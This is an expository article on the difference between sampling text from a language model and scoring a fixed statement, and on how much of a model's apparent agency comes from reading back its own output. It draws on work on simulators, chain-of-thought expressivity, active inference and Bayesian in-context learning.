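# Sampling text versus scoring a statement: how much of a language model's apparent agency comes from reading its own output

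## Two ways to use a language model

A language model is a program, today nearly always a large neural network, that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on enormous amounts of writing to predict what comes next, given the text so far. Further training, called post-training, teaches it to follow instructions and answer questions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models trained this way.

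People can use the same trained network in two ways. The familiar way is to generate text. The network produces a small piece of text, adds that piece to its input, and repeats this until it has written an answer, a story or a computer program. The other way is to score a statement, where someone supplies a finished sentence and the network only returns the probability of that sentence.

Text sampled from a language model often seems to come from someone. It has a tone and opinions, and it may contain a plan that the later text follows. This apparent writer is the persona, the character or author whose text the model is producing. The probability a model assigns to a statement gives no such impression. Researchers disagree about why, and much of the disagreement depends on details of how the models work.

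### From text to next-token probabilities

Software first cuts a text into tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The network then runs once over the whole text (a "forward pass") and produces a score (a "logit") for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum.

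A standard textbook, Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), works through an example with a four-word vocabulary. After the words "So long and thanks for", an imaginary network scores "all" at 1.2, "the" at 0.9, "your" at 0.1 and "that" at −0.5. The softmax converts these scores to probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08.

A forward pass gives probabilities for one next token. The chain rule of probability extends this to a text of any length:

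P(x₁ … xₙ) = ∏ₜ P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

The probability of the whole text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. Writing and scoring both use these conditional probabilities.

### Writing: the sampling loop

To write, ordinary program code wraps the network in a sampling loop:

1. Run a forward pass over the text so far.
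2. Pick one token, using the resulting probabilities.
3. Append that token to the text.
4. Go back to step 1 with the longer text, and stop when the picked token is the one that marks the end.

This is called autoregressive generation. In the textbook example, if the loop picks "all", the second pass runs over "So long and thanks for all" and gives "the" a probability of .77. If the loop had picked "your", the second pass would have run over a different text and produced a different list. Later predictions therefore depend on tokens that the loop itself picked. This dependence, called self-conditioning, follows from step 3, so nobody has to build it in.

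Step 2 leaves a choice open. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token. Random sampling draws in proportion to the probabilities, so "all" comes up about 44 times in a hundred. Temperature, written τ, adjusts how adventurous the draw is: the code divides every logit by τ before the softmax. Values below 1 push probability toward the top token, and values above 1 spread it out. Jurafsky and Martin give these figures for their four tokens:

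| Next token | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all | .95 | .59 | .44 | .27 |
| the | .05 | .32 | .33 | .26 |
| your | 0 | .07 | .15 | .24 |
| that | 0 | .02 | .08 | .23 |

Developers adjust sampling settings to avoid two problems. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, produces generic and repetitive text. Plain random sampling regularly picks odd tokens because, although each one is improbable, there are so many of them. Users do not always control these settings. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature a user sends.

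Greedy decoding removes the randomness from generation, so the same prompt yields the same text every time. Each token still goes back into the model and affects the next one, so self-conditioning does not require randomness.

### Scoring: the one-shot probability query

We can also fix the continuation "all the" in advance and compute its probability after "So long and thanks for". The chain rule gives .44 × .77 ≈ .34. In practice, people add logarithms because the product of many probabilities soon becomes too small for a computer to represent: ln .44 + ln .77 = −0.82 − 0.26 = −1.08.

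This is a one-shot probability query, and it uses the same two numbers as the loop. The factor .77 still depends on "all" coming first, but the questioner supplied "all" instead of the loop picking it, and the answer, −1.08, is never fed back as input. The two uses agree on the probability, since random sampling at temperature 1 would write "all the" in about 34 runs out of 100.

A questioner scoring a fixed string knows every token from the start, so one pass can score them all. The sampling loop has to pick the first token before it can begin its second pass. Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025), in *From Understanding to Generation*, count one pass to score a fixed answer, K passes to choose among K answers, and one pass per token to write an answer out.

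A model can be queried in several ways, and the choice affects the result. Summing the log-probabilities of a fixed string's tokens tends to favor short strings, because every further token lowers the total (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026, *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*). For example, "all" scores −0.82 and beats "all the" at −1.08. Dividing each score by the string's number of characters gives −0.27 and −0.15, which reverses the order. Another correction subtracts the string's log-probability without the question in front of it, so that phrases common in any context lose their advantage.

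One can also ask a model directly whether an answer is true. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave models a question, a proposed answer such as "George Washington", and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". They called the probability of "(A)" as the next token P(True). On a broad collection of test questions with ready-made answers, their largest model was well calibrated except near the extremes, where it was overconfident. Calibrated means that about 70 percent of the answers it rates 70 percent likely are right. Answers the model had sampled itself were harder to judge. For these, P(True) was typically close to 50 percent and poorly calibrated when the prompt had no worked examples, and adding examples improved it.

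Benchmarks often use multiple choice instead. In the cloze version, the network scores the full text of each answer, and the prompt doesn't list the other answers. In the lettered version, the prompt lists the answers and the network scores only "A", "B", "C" or "D". In a hybrid version, the prompt lists the answers but the network scores their full text. Kadavath and colleagues thought it crucial to list the answers, because otherwise the probability of a right answer is split among paraphrases, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

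Such choices can greatly affect the results. Qian and colleagues ranked six small Norwegian models under two setups, which differed in the form of the question and in how they computed and combined the scores. The two rankings were largely the reverse of each other. A single one-shot figure therefore means little unless the reader knows how the query was put together.

A score also doesn't reliably predict what the model would write when sampled. Hangya and colleagues followed eight open models through training. On trivia questions, success at choosing among answers correlated with the quality of written answers (.87 on average). For the log-probability of the correct answer alone, the correlation was −.58, though with so few checkpoints that could be chance. One weakness of scoring only the correct answer is that it doesn't show whether a wrong answer is more probable.

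Outsiders can use many commercial language models only by sampling text, which the model reads back as it writes. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, scored fixed answers on models with public weights but had to let closed models write their answers, because their makers do not expose the probabilities needed for scoring.

### A likely sentence and a true one

A high score means that a text is probable under the model, not that it is true. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) report that after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. For plain statements about which country a city is in, log-probability and truth correlated at .85, but for the negated versions the correlation was −.63. For statements about the meaning of Spanish words, the two figures were .95 and −.89.

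Another source of the gap, besides negation, is that models learn from what people have reason to write. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, mention that language models lean toward describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom say that a banana is yellow.

*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) puts the point formally. Each text z comes from a speaker in some belief state w, and a model trained on everybody's text learns the mixture:

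P(z) = Σ_w P(w) · P(z | w)

A text can be probable because it sounds like a medieval literary character, whether or not it is true. The belief state is a latent variable, meaning that it helps explain the text but does not appear in it. Each further sentence shifts the weights on possible speakers toward those who would have written it, and the updated weights are the posterior.

Wagner and Abend add that continuing a text and answering a question call for different probabilities. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. A model that continues stories about the coin should produce "heads" as often as such stories do. A model that has to predict the toss should put all its probability on "heads", because that guess is right most often. The probability of the word "heads" need not be 60 percent in either case. They propose that the model instead write out its estimate, "60 percent",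 in its answer. They concede that these written estimates are often poorly calibrated, but cite evidence that token probabilities are worse. The estimate also then passes through the sampling loop, if only for a few tokens.

P(True) is at least about the claim rather than the sentence expressing it. It is still the probability of a token after a prompt, and whether it matches the facts needs testing case by case.

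### What carries over from one step to the next

After the loop has written a hundred tokens, the network's weights are still the same. Step 1 takes only text as input, so only the text can carry over to the next iteration.

The only record of each random draw is the resulting token. The probabilities can be recovered, because running the model again on "So long and thanks for" gives the same figures, .44 for "all" and .33 for "the". But only the text shows that the draw then picked "all". Kadavath and colleagues point out that a language model also typically has no explicit way to tell its own tokens from tokens somebody else supplied.

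To save time, real systems cache activations, the intermediate results that the network computed for each earlier token, and reread them at later steps. The system processes the prompt in one pass and then, as *InfoFlow KV* (2026) describes, adds one entry per layer to the cache for each token it generates. The text and the weights together determine what the cache contains, so it is not a separate private memory, though it can look like one. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the cache and recomputed everything from scratch. Under greedy decoding, six models of up to 4 billion parameters produced exactly the same 30 tokens as they had with the cache.

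The activations may well hold information that the text does not show, and later steps can use it. A second copy of the network, given only the text, would compute the same information.

### The function, the process and the agent

In *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, Cleo Nardo (2023) uses "static GPT" for the function from a text to next-token probabilities, and "dynamic GPT" for the process that results from running this function on its own output. GPT is OpenAI's line of language models, but the distinction applies to any language model. A one-shot query runs the function once and does not feed the output back in.

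Nardo notes that the network accepts a limited number of tokens, so once the text fills that window, each new token pushes out the oldest. After a sampled token leaves the window, it can influence later steps only through its effect on the text generated since.

The process also has properties that don't apply to the function. If the window is filled with zeros, the most likely next token is another zero, which leaves the window unchanged. The process is then stuck, which can't happen to a single forward pass because it has no history. Nardo compares the process and the function to a chess program and the processor it runs on. The processor carries out every step, but studying it is a poor way to understand the chess. Nardo also thought the process was more likely than the function to be agentic.

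That word needs a definition. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, an overview from the research organisation LawZero, break agency into three components:

- **Affordances** are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
- **Goal-directedness** is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal, and to favour behaviour that fits the preference. A chess engine prefers winning to losing. A classifier that simply fits its data has no preference, but one that artificially counts one class double does.
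- **Intelligence** is the efficient acquisition and use of knowledge, through learning, memory and inference.

Each component is a matter of degree, and a system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three.

By this measure, the sampling loop widens the model's affordances. A one-shot query can only return a number, but the loop produces text, which a scaffold (ordinary program code that calls the model repeatedly and acts on its outputs) can turn into commands. It is harder to say whether the loop also adds goal-directedness. Fornasiere and colleagues hold that a model of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor, but they observe that text sampled from it often looks agentic because the model imitates humans, who are agents.

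There are four main views on how much of a model's apparent agency depends on the loop in which it reads its own output, and they do not all exclude one another. The first is that the loop creates the agent, because a persona gains stable plans and traits as each sampled token commits it to something. The second is that the loop only reveals dispositions the network would have anyway. The third is that sampled tokens are the model's own actions, and that a model draws false conclusions if it treats them as evidence about the world. The fourth, held by LawZero among others, concerns design. On this view, a system can answer questions by scoring statements, and its builders can keep the loop out of the part that people have to trust.

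## The view that the loop makes the agent

On the first view, agency belongs to a running process made up of the network, the sampling loop and the growing text. The network alone makes no choices, so it cannot stick to any. Nardo leans toward this view, but *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* leaves the argument for a later article.

Proponents often compare the network to a law of physics. Physical law governs everything a chess player does, but only the player wants to win. The simulator account, which came out of the AI alignment community, draws the same distinction for language models. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, call the apparent characters "simulacra" and use "simulator" for the model, sampling loop and user interface that together produce them. They hold that the simulator has no beliefs, goals or agency of its own. A simulacrum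 can appear to have all of these, but it exists only while the simulator runs.

Pretraining, the first stage of training, gives one reason to look for agency outside the network. The network's predictions never become part of the text it is learning from, so training doesn't reward a prediction for its effect on later tokens. By contrast, training a chess program through play favors the moves that lead to wins. If a network trained only to predict still produces text in which a character pursues an aim, the aim seems to belong to the character rather than to the network. The argument is weaker for models also trained with reinforcement learning, where developers sample whole answers and reward the good ones.

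### How sampled choices settle on a persona

Suppose that a story could have come from either of two authors, one bold and one cautious, and that a model gives them equal probability. The story calls for three choices. The bold author makes the bold choice with probability .8 each time, and the cautious author makes it with probability .2. An ideal predictor weighs the two authors by Bayes' rule:

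P(bold author | text) = P(text | bold author) · P(bold author) / P(text)

The first choice is a coin flip, since .5 × .8 + .5 × .2 = .5. Suppose the loop happens to draw the bold option. That choice is now in the text, and the text is four times as likely to have come from the bold author. If the loop keeps drawing bold, the numbers develop like this:

| Bold choices in the text | Posterior on the bold author | Probability that the next choice is bold |
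| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | .50 | .50 |
| 1 | .80 | .68 |
| 2 | .94 | .76 |
| 3 | .98 | .79 |

The probability of three bold choices in a row is .50 × .68 × .76 ≈ .26. Three cautious choices are equally likely, so all three choices agree in 52 percent of runs.

Asking for each choice in a separate query, with no earlier answers in the input, removes the loop. If each answer is sampled from the returned probabilities, every choice is an independent coin flip, and all three agree in only 25 percent of cases.

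In the looped version, the first draw was random and each later draw depended on the text so far. Nobody picked an author, but the results look just as they would if somebody had picked one at the start, because either author working alone would make three matching choices 52 percent of the time (.8³ + .2³ = .52). A reader who sees only the finished text can't tell whether an author was picked.

The loop contributes most when the model's probabilities are spread most evenly across possible authors. If the bold author starts with a probability of .9, three separate queries agree 42 percent of the time, and the figure with the loop is still 52 percent. If that probability starts at 1, both figures are 52 percent and the loop adds nothing. Shanahan and colleagues note that companies use prompts and fine-tuning to give commercial chatbots friendly, helpful and polite personas. The better this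 works, the less the persona's steadiness depends on the loop.

The length of the context window matters too. If the model's input held only the latest choice, the posterior would never rise above .80, and all three choices would agree in 46 percent of runs. More generally, Nardo argues that longer windows hold more evidence about the author, which makes a persona harder to leave.

Some choices also commit the persona far more than others. Nardo describes a toy model with two authors, one of whom only ever writes friendly tokens. The other pretends to be friendly, but after a first unfriendly token writes only unfriendly ones. If the two start out equally likely and the pretender slips with probability .1 at each token, ten friendly tokens lower the pretender's probability only from .50 to .26, while a single unfriendly token raises it to 1. The process always ends up producing only unfriendly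 tokens, because no finite window of friendly text can rule out the pretender.

Real networks only approximate Bayes' rule, and they sometimes repeat themselves for reasons unrelated to an author. The example still shows how a stable character can come from a model that started with no particular character.

### Role play and twenty questions

Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot's behavior as role play. A hidden prompt sets the scene and sketches a character, and the model continues the script. They say improvisational theater is a better comparison than an actor who has studied a part. At each point, a range of characters could have produced the text so far. They call this range a superposition, meaning a probability distribution. Each sampled token narrows the range a little.

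Shanahan and colleagues' main illustration is the game of twenty questions, in which a user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it and then asks yes-or-no questions. A human player picks an object and sticks to it, but according to the paper, the chatbot picks nothing and only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If eight objects are equally likely at first and every question splits the remaining ones evenly, three sampled answers leave one object, which neither the user nor the chatbot chose.

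They suggest a test in which the user regenerates the reply where the chatbot reveals its object. Sometimes the chatbot will name a different object that also fits all the answers, which couldn't happen if it had settled on one at the start. They present this as something any user can try, and report no measurements.

The reasoning is sound, because the network's activations depend only on the text and the weights. If the activations had encoded a teapot as the chosen object early in the game, every new attempt would start from the same activations and should name the teapot. But getting "teapot" every time doesn't show that the choice was made early, since the chatbot may only have a strong tendency to say "teapot".

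In a footnote, they say that this shortcoming is easy to fix by having the chatbot write down an object in a monologue that the user doesn't see. Many current models write hidden reasoning before they answer, so they can play the game as a human would. This supports the view that the loop matters, since the commitment is again a token that the model wrote and later reads.

### From traits to plans

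A plan can work like a trait. Suppose a character has to get from Oslo to Rome, and each of four later scenes could suit either a train journey or a flight. If separate queries choose train or flight for each scene at even odds, all four scenes agree in one case out of eight. If the loop instead first draws the sentence "I'll take the train," each later scene might suit the train with probability .95, because people in stories mostly do what they have just said they will do. All four scenes would then suit the train in about 81 percent of runs.

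That one sentence has more effect than three bold choices did, because it bears directly on every later scene. It also acts as a kind of memory while it stays in the context window. A model can copy an important detail later in the text before the original leaves the window.

One objection is that training a model only to predict text does little to teach it this copying. Human writers rarely repeat facts to keep them inside a 2,048-token window, so a model that imitates them well wouldn't either, unless the repetition suited the text. A scaffold can avoid the problem by having the model write a summary and putting it at the top of the next prompt.

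A plan in the text guides the persona, whether the model or a user wrote it. If a user had typed "I'll take the train", the later scenes would change in the same way. Shanahan and colleagues point out that users can, deliberately or not, talk a chatbot into a part quite unlike the one its makers intended. The network may also hold part of a plan in its activations before writing any of it down, and researchers have tested this by experiment.

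### Written steps as memory and computation

Writing also lets a model compute for longer. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position in the text draw on earlier positions. Within one pass, a result from layer 10 can only affect layer 11 and above, so a network with 80 layers can't perform a chain of dependent steps more than 80 layers long, however long the text is. When the loop appends a token, though, a result from the top layer goes back in at the bottom. A thousand written tokens allow a chain of up to 80,000 layers, although only a single token carries the result back each time.

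Nardo described a single pass as computing only "O(1)" functions and the loop as "practically Turing-complete". Both descriptions need correcting.

O(1) describes work that doesn't grow with the size of the input. The number of layers is constant, but the work grows because attention compares each token with the ones before it. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A maximum window limits the work, but a maximum input size would do the same for any program.

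The more exact description uses TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, report that essentially all known results place transformers without written steps inside TC⁰. This class includes some useful tasks, such as checking whether a text contains more A's than B's, but it probably excludes tracking five cups through a long series of swaps.

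Tracking the cups is easy when the model writes out its steps. It writes the new order of the cups after each swap, so each pass only has to apply the next swap to the latest order. Intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer are called a chain of thought.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much such steps add. The amount depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, n:

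| Written steps | Problems that transformers can solve |
| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems solvable with memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | Everything a finite-state machine can do, such as tracking the cups, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time, known as P |

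At its core, the proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording what the machine wrote and which way it moved. No token contains the whole tape, so to read the symbol at the current position, the transformer adds up the past moves, finds the last step at which the machine was at that position, and looks up what it wrote there.

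Finding that earlier step requires a workaround, because attention computes averages and the method needs sums. A tape position of 3 therefore appears as 3/6 at step 6 and as 3/12 at step 12. Merrill and Sabharwal attach a second number to each, giving the pairs (3/6, 1/6) and (3/12, 1/12). Both pairs point in the same direction, so they become identical when the network scales them to the same length, which lets it match the two steps.

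The result holds for an idealized transformer:

- The precision of its arithmetic grows with the logarithm of the text's length.
- Its attention is "saturated", which means that it divides its weight equally among the best-matching positions and ignores the rest. Real models use a softmax.
- Each position attends to earlier positions but not to itself.
- The network can normalize a chosen part of its activations, a slight extension of what standard models do.
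- The window has no limit.

Merrill and Sabharwal also chose the weights by hand, so they proved that a suitable transformer exists, but not that training would find it.

The claim about the cups also depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than P, which nobody had proved when Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote in August 2026. If the two were equal, circuits of fixed depth could track the cups. But these idealized transformers can certainly solve some problems in many passes that they can't solve in one. A Turing machine can simulate a single pass in roughly n² time, while a transformer that writes n³ steps can do whatever a Turing machine does in n³ time. A classical theorem proves that some problems solvable in n³ time can't be solved in roughly n² time. The conjecture is needed only to show that particular problems, such as the cups, can't be solved in a single pass.

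Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that the gains continue. For budgets of at least n steps, raising the budget to a power even slightly above 1 lets transformers solve more problems. For example, they can solve more with n^1.01 steps than with n. The proof doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture, but it does assume a similarly idealized transformer.

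Nardo's "Turing-complete" goes too far in the other direction. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape, while an ordinary sampling loop has a window of fixed size. Nardo makes this point elsewhere in the same essay and calculates that GPT-3's window can hold about 10^9628 different texts. Because that number is finite, a loop that never stops under greedy decoding must eventually return to a text its window has already held, and from then on it repeats forever.

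*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) and *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) remove the limit by changing the loop. Their window moves along a string one token at a time, and new tokens go on the end of the string, possibly far beyond the window. The string then acts as unlimited memory. The process matches a Lag system, a 1963 model of computation as powerful as a Turing machine. An ordinary chatbot loop discards the oldest tokens once the window is full, so a model is Turing-complete only with outside storage and code to manage it.

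This matters for agency because many kinds of planning are serial. A chess player considers a move, then the reply, then the answer to the reply. A model that writes these steps down can follow the line much further than its layers would otherwise allow. The loop lets the model produce the steps, but someone who already has them can check them with a one-shot query. In the cup problem, each line depends only on the line before, so one pass can check all the lines at once.

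None of this gives the model a goal. In Fornasiere and colleagues' terms, longer computation adds intelligence, but a transformer that tracks cups has no preference about where they end up.

### A different loop, through the world

In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) agree that agency depends on a loop, but theirs runs from an action, through its effects on the world, and back to the system that acted.

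They start from active inference, the neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts what its senses will report and tries to keep its errors small. Suppose a woman expects to be holding a cup of tea in a moment, but her hand is empty. She can give up the expectation or pick up the cup. According to the theory, the brain uses the same machinery for both. Kulveit says that neuroscientists largely accept the part about predicting the senses, but that the part about action is more controversial.

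On this account, pretraining resembles perception: the model takes in text and improves its predictions. Its outputs are actions, because people post them online and carry out the plans in them. But the model mostly doesn't perceive the results. Its weights stay fixed, and the effects of what it wrote reach a later model only if they turn up in new training data, perhaps a year later. Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to speed up this feedback by training on conversations with users or by updating models continuously. They predicted that faster feedback would make models more agentic and more self-aware, much as someone watching a building through dozens of security cameras can find himself on the screens by waving a hand.

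In the podcast interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan asked why it isn't enough that a language model already perceives its own actions by reading every token it samples. Kulveit answered that it "sort of is", but only while the model is running, and compared it to a short-term memory that is never stored. He offered a guess he called very speculative: a model with no such loop in most of its training would have a poor grasp of cause and effect, and a long enough conversation might partly make up for this.

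The two loops also give the model different kinds of information. Reading back "I'll take the train" gives it information about the character's plan, while reading that all trains are canceled gives it information about the world. The sampling loop on its own supplies only the first kind, so a chatbot that answers from its training alone could write about the journey at length without learning that the trains were canceled.

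Scaffolds have narrowed the gap since 2023. A coding agent writes a program, runs it and reads the error message, so the effect of its action appears in its input within seconds. Kulveit and colleagues had already counted web search and reinforcement learning as minimal versions of the closed loop, but they noted that what a model does in use didn't feed into its later training.

Even a fast loop wouldn't be enough, because a system that only tried to avoid prediction errors would tend to make its surroundings predictable and do nothing more. Active inference therefore adds "fixed priors", expectations that evidence can't change. A human body "expects" to be at a certain temperature. When it gets cold, that expectation doesn't change, so the person has to find a sweater. Kulveit agreed with Filan that a model that has only been pretrained has nothing like this. He suggested that post-training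 might supply something similar by fixing the model's expectations about what a helpful assistant would say. Filan objected that people can remove the safety training from very large models for under a hundred dollars, so its effects can't be very deep. Kulveit granted that humans are different, because their bodily needs are present from the beginning and influence everything they learn afterward.

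The closed loop could also have effects that don't require an agent. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* gives the example of a model that finds a very good way to explain a formula. People learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blogs. The next model trains on those pages, and training strengthens whatever computation produced the explanation. In effect, the first model has pulled the world toward its own predictions. Such feedback through the world can look like the pursuit of a goal without requiring one, so Kulveit's loop has to pass the same test as the sampling loop.

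### Consistency without a goal

The two-author arithmetic applies equally to things that have no aims. Suppose the first lines of a poem could belong to a Shakespearean sonnet or to a poem without rhyme. Each rhyme makes the sonnet more probable, which makes the next rhyme more probable, and after twelve lines the model gives a closing couplet a high probability. The text keeps to one form and moves toward a particular ending, but nobody concludes from this that the sonnet has an aim.

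A persona's consistency is weak evidence that it has goals. A better test is whether it looks for another way when its plan is blocked. If a character taking the train to Rome learns that the trains aren't running, text that was only consistent might go on describing stations and dining cars, while a character who wants to reach Rome would look for a bus. Language models can easily write the search for a bus, because people do this in stories and in life, so by this test the persona does behave as if it had a goal.

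The character may not get to Rome, however. In a comedy of errors, the same model will also have the character miss the bus, because such mishaps are typical of the genre. If the story has a thief and a detective, the loop continues both of their plans, and at most one can succeed. The process as a whole isn't trying to bring about what either of them wants, which is a problem for the claim that the running process is itself an agent. It is less of a problem for Shanahan and colleagues, who ascribe apparent goals only to the characters. But they concede that the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look "a little moot" once the character can send emails.

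An assistant trained by reinforcement learning is a harder case. It plays more or less the same character in every conversation, and its developers rewarded it for completing tasks, so no genre requires it to fail. If such an assistant keeps finding another bus, "wants to get there" is a fair description. But the rewards changed the weights before the loop ran on the user's request.

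## The view that the loop only reveals what the model already contains

On this view, the network's probabilities determine in advance which personas and plans can appear and how often, and the loop only picks one of them. If training has already fixed an assistant's habits in the weights, the loop may add little.

This view rests on an identity that Karan and Du (2025) state in *Reasoning with Sampling*: drawing tokens one at a time from the model's conditional probabilities amounts to drawing a whole text from the joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible text. Scoring a text computes its probability under the same distribution. The identity is exact at temperature 1 if the code doesn't discard improbable tokens.

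### Every persona already has a score

Take again the story with two equally likely authors, one bold and one cautious. Three choices allow eight different stories, and the chain rule gives each a score:

| Story | Score of each | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bold all three times | .26 | .26 |
| Cautious all three times | .26 | .26 |
| Any of the six mixed stories | .08 | .48 |

These scores are enough to calculate, before sampling any text, that the character will be consistent in 52 percent of runs. Three separate queries gave matching choices in only 25 percent of cases because each query covered just one choice. A query for the whole string "bold, bold, bold" would have returned .26, about twice the probability for three independent coin flips.

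The same goes for plans. If the loop can produce a story in which a character announces a train journey and then takes it, the model already gave that story a score before anyone ran the loop.

### The average stays where it was

After a bold first choice, the probability of a second bold choice is .68, and after a cautious one it is .32. Each first choice happens half the time, so the average is .5 × .68 + .5 × .32 = .5, the same as the one-shot answer at the start of the story. After two choices, the probability that the third is bold is .76 in 34 percent of runs, .50 in 32 percent and .24 in 34 percent. The average is still .5, even as the loop settles each run into its own pattern.

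A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. When a model samples text at temperature 1, its probability for any fixed future event, such as the character reaching Rome, is a martingale. This follows from the chain rule of probability, so it holds for every model, good or bad.

Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale*, proved a version for single tokens. At each step, they assign 1 to the drawn token and 0 to every other token, then subtract the model's probabilities. The expected total of these errors over a run is zero. They also showed that the expected squared size of the total equals the expected sum of 1 − p over the drawn tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each one. Measurements on eight Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 72 billion parameters agreed with the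 formula. The measured value was 862 against a predicted 865 for the smallest Llama, and 210 against 214 for the largest Qwen. The formula follows from the definition of sampling, so this agreement is not evidence that a model's predictions are sensible.

### Testing real models

In the two-author story, the prediction for the next choice also equals the average prediction for the tenth. This always holds when the order of the choices doesn't matter, a condition statisticians call exchangeability, but the chain rule alone doesn't guarantee it. A model could become slightly more likely to pick the bold option with every choice it writes, whichever way the earlier ones went. Its scores would include this trend, so sampling and scoring would still agree, but its prediction for the next choice would no longer match how the story usually goes later on.

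Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this stricter property in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They explain it with a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. Suppose a model predicts the result for one of the remaining patients, then invents results for the others, reads them back and predicts again. The invented results contain no new information about the drug, so the second prediction should equal the first when averaged over many inventions. If it doesn't, the model's own output has shifted its prediction, which Falck and colleagues call an "introspective hallucination".

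In their main experiment, the researchers gave models a series of zeros and ones in which ones had a known frequency of .3, .5 or .7. Llama 2, Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each continued the series many times. The researchers then checked whether the average value stayed constant along the generated series, and whether draws far apart were as strongly related as neighboring ones. For comparison, they put an ideal Bayesian predictor through the same procedure and computed the range in which 95 percent of its results fell.

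With 50 values given and 25 generated, most models stayed within that range, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures became more frequent when the models generated 100 values. The models did worse on other data. When the values came from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main setup. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

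Falck and colleagues point out that longer runs give a model more chances to go wrong. If a model abandons the task with probability .01 at each step, it does so in 22 percent of 25-step runs and 63 percent of 100-step runs.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that real models aren't exact Bayesian predictors, but argue that the departures can make predictions only slightly worse. After 256 symbols, predictions from two Qwen2.5 models, mixed with 1 percent of a uniform guess, were only 0.011 to 0.039 bits per symbol worse than ideal. However, the researchers supplied the symbols and scored one prediction at a time. A bias that hardly matters in one prediction can still build up when the model's own samples become its input.

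Ordinary written reasoning moves the average too. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) had six models reason about forecasting questions, contested opinions from a Reddit forum and decisions on conference papers. At each stage, another model rated how strongly the text supported a claim, from 0 to 1. If a reasoner updates rationally, its current belief doesn't predict the direction of its next update. The researchers fitted a line relating each update to the belief before it. A positive slope means that stronger beliefs tend to gain more or lose less.

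When the models reasoned by chain of thought, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged .04 for forecasts, .09 for paper decisions and .10 for opinions. With a slope of .10, a claim that starts at .8 gains .03 more per step, on average, than one that starts at .5. These results suggest that a model's first answer is a biased guide to where its reasoning will end. They don't test the identity, because the ratings measure what the models wrote, not their token probabilities.

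The second view therefore holds for the whole distribution but not for a single query. If a generated series drifts, the drift is already in the joint distribution, and scoring every possible series would reveal it, though asking only about the next value would not.

### Low temperature turns a tendency into a rule

Many systems don't sample at temperature 1. At temperature τ, the code in effect raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. At τ = .5, a probability of .68 becomes .68² / (.68² + .32²) = .82. If the first choice is still a coin flip, the two-author story changes as follows:

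| Temperature | Second choice is bold after a bold first | All three choices agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | .59 | 38% |
| 1 | .68 | 52% |
| .5 | .82 | 75% |
| .1 | .9995 | 99.9% |
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 100% |

The network is the same in every row. A persona can therefore look much more committed than the model's probabilities warrant.

Because the two authors are evenly matched, temperatures above zero leave the overall share of bold choices at one half. If the bold author starts slightly ahead, at .6, changing the temperature also changes that share. The first choice is then bold with probability .56. Greedy decoding always takes the bold choice, and every run is bold throughout, although the model assigns that story a probability of only .31.

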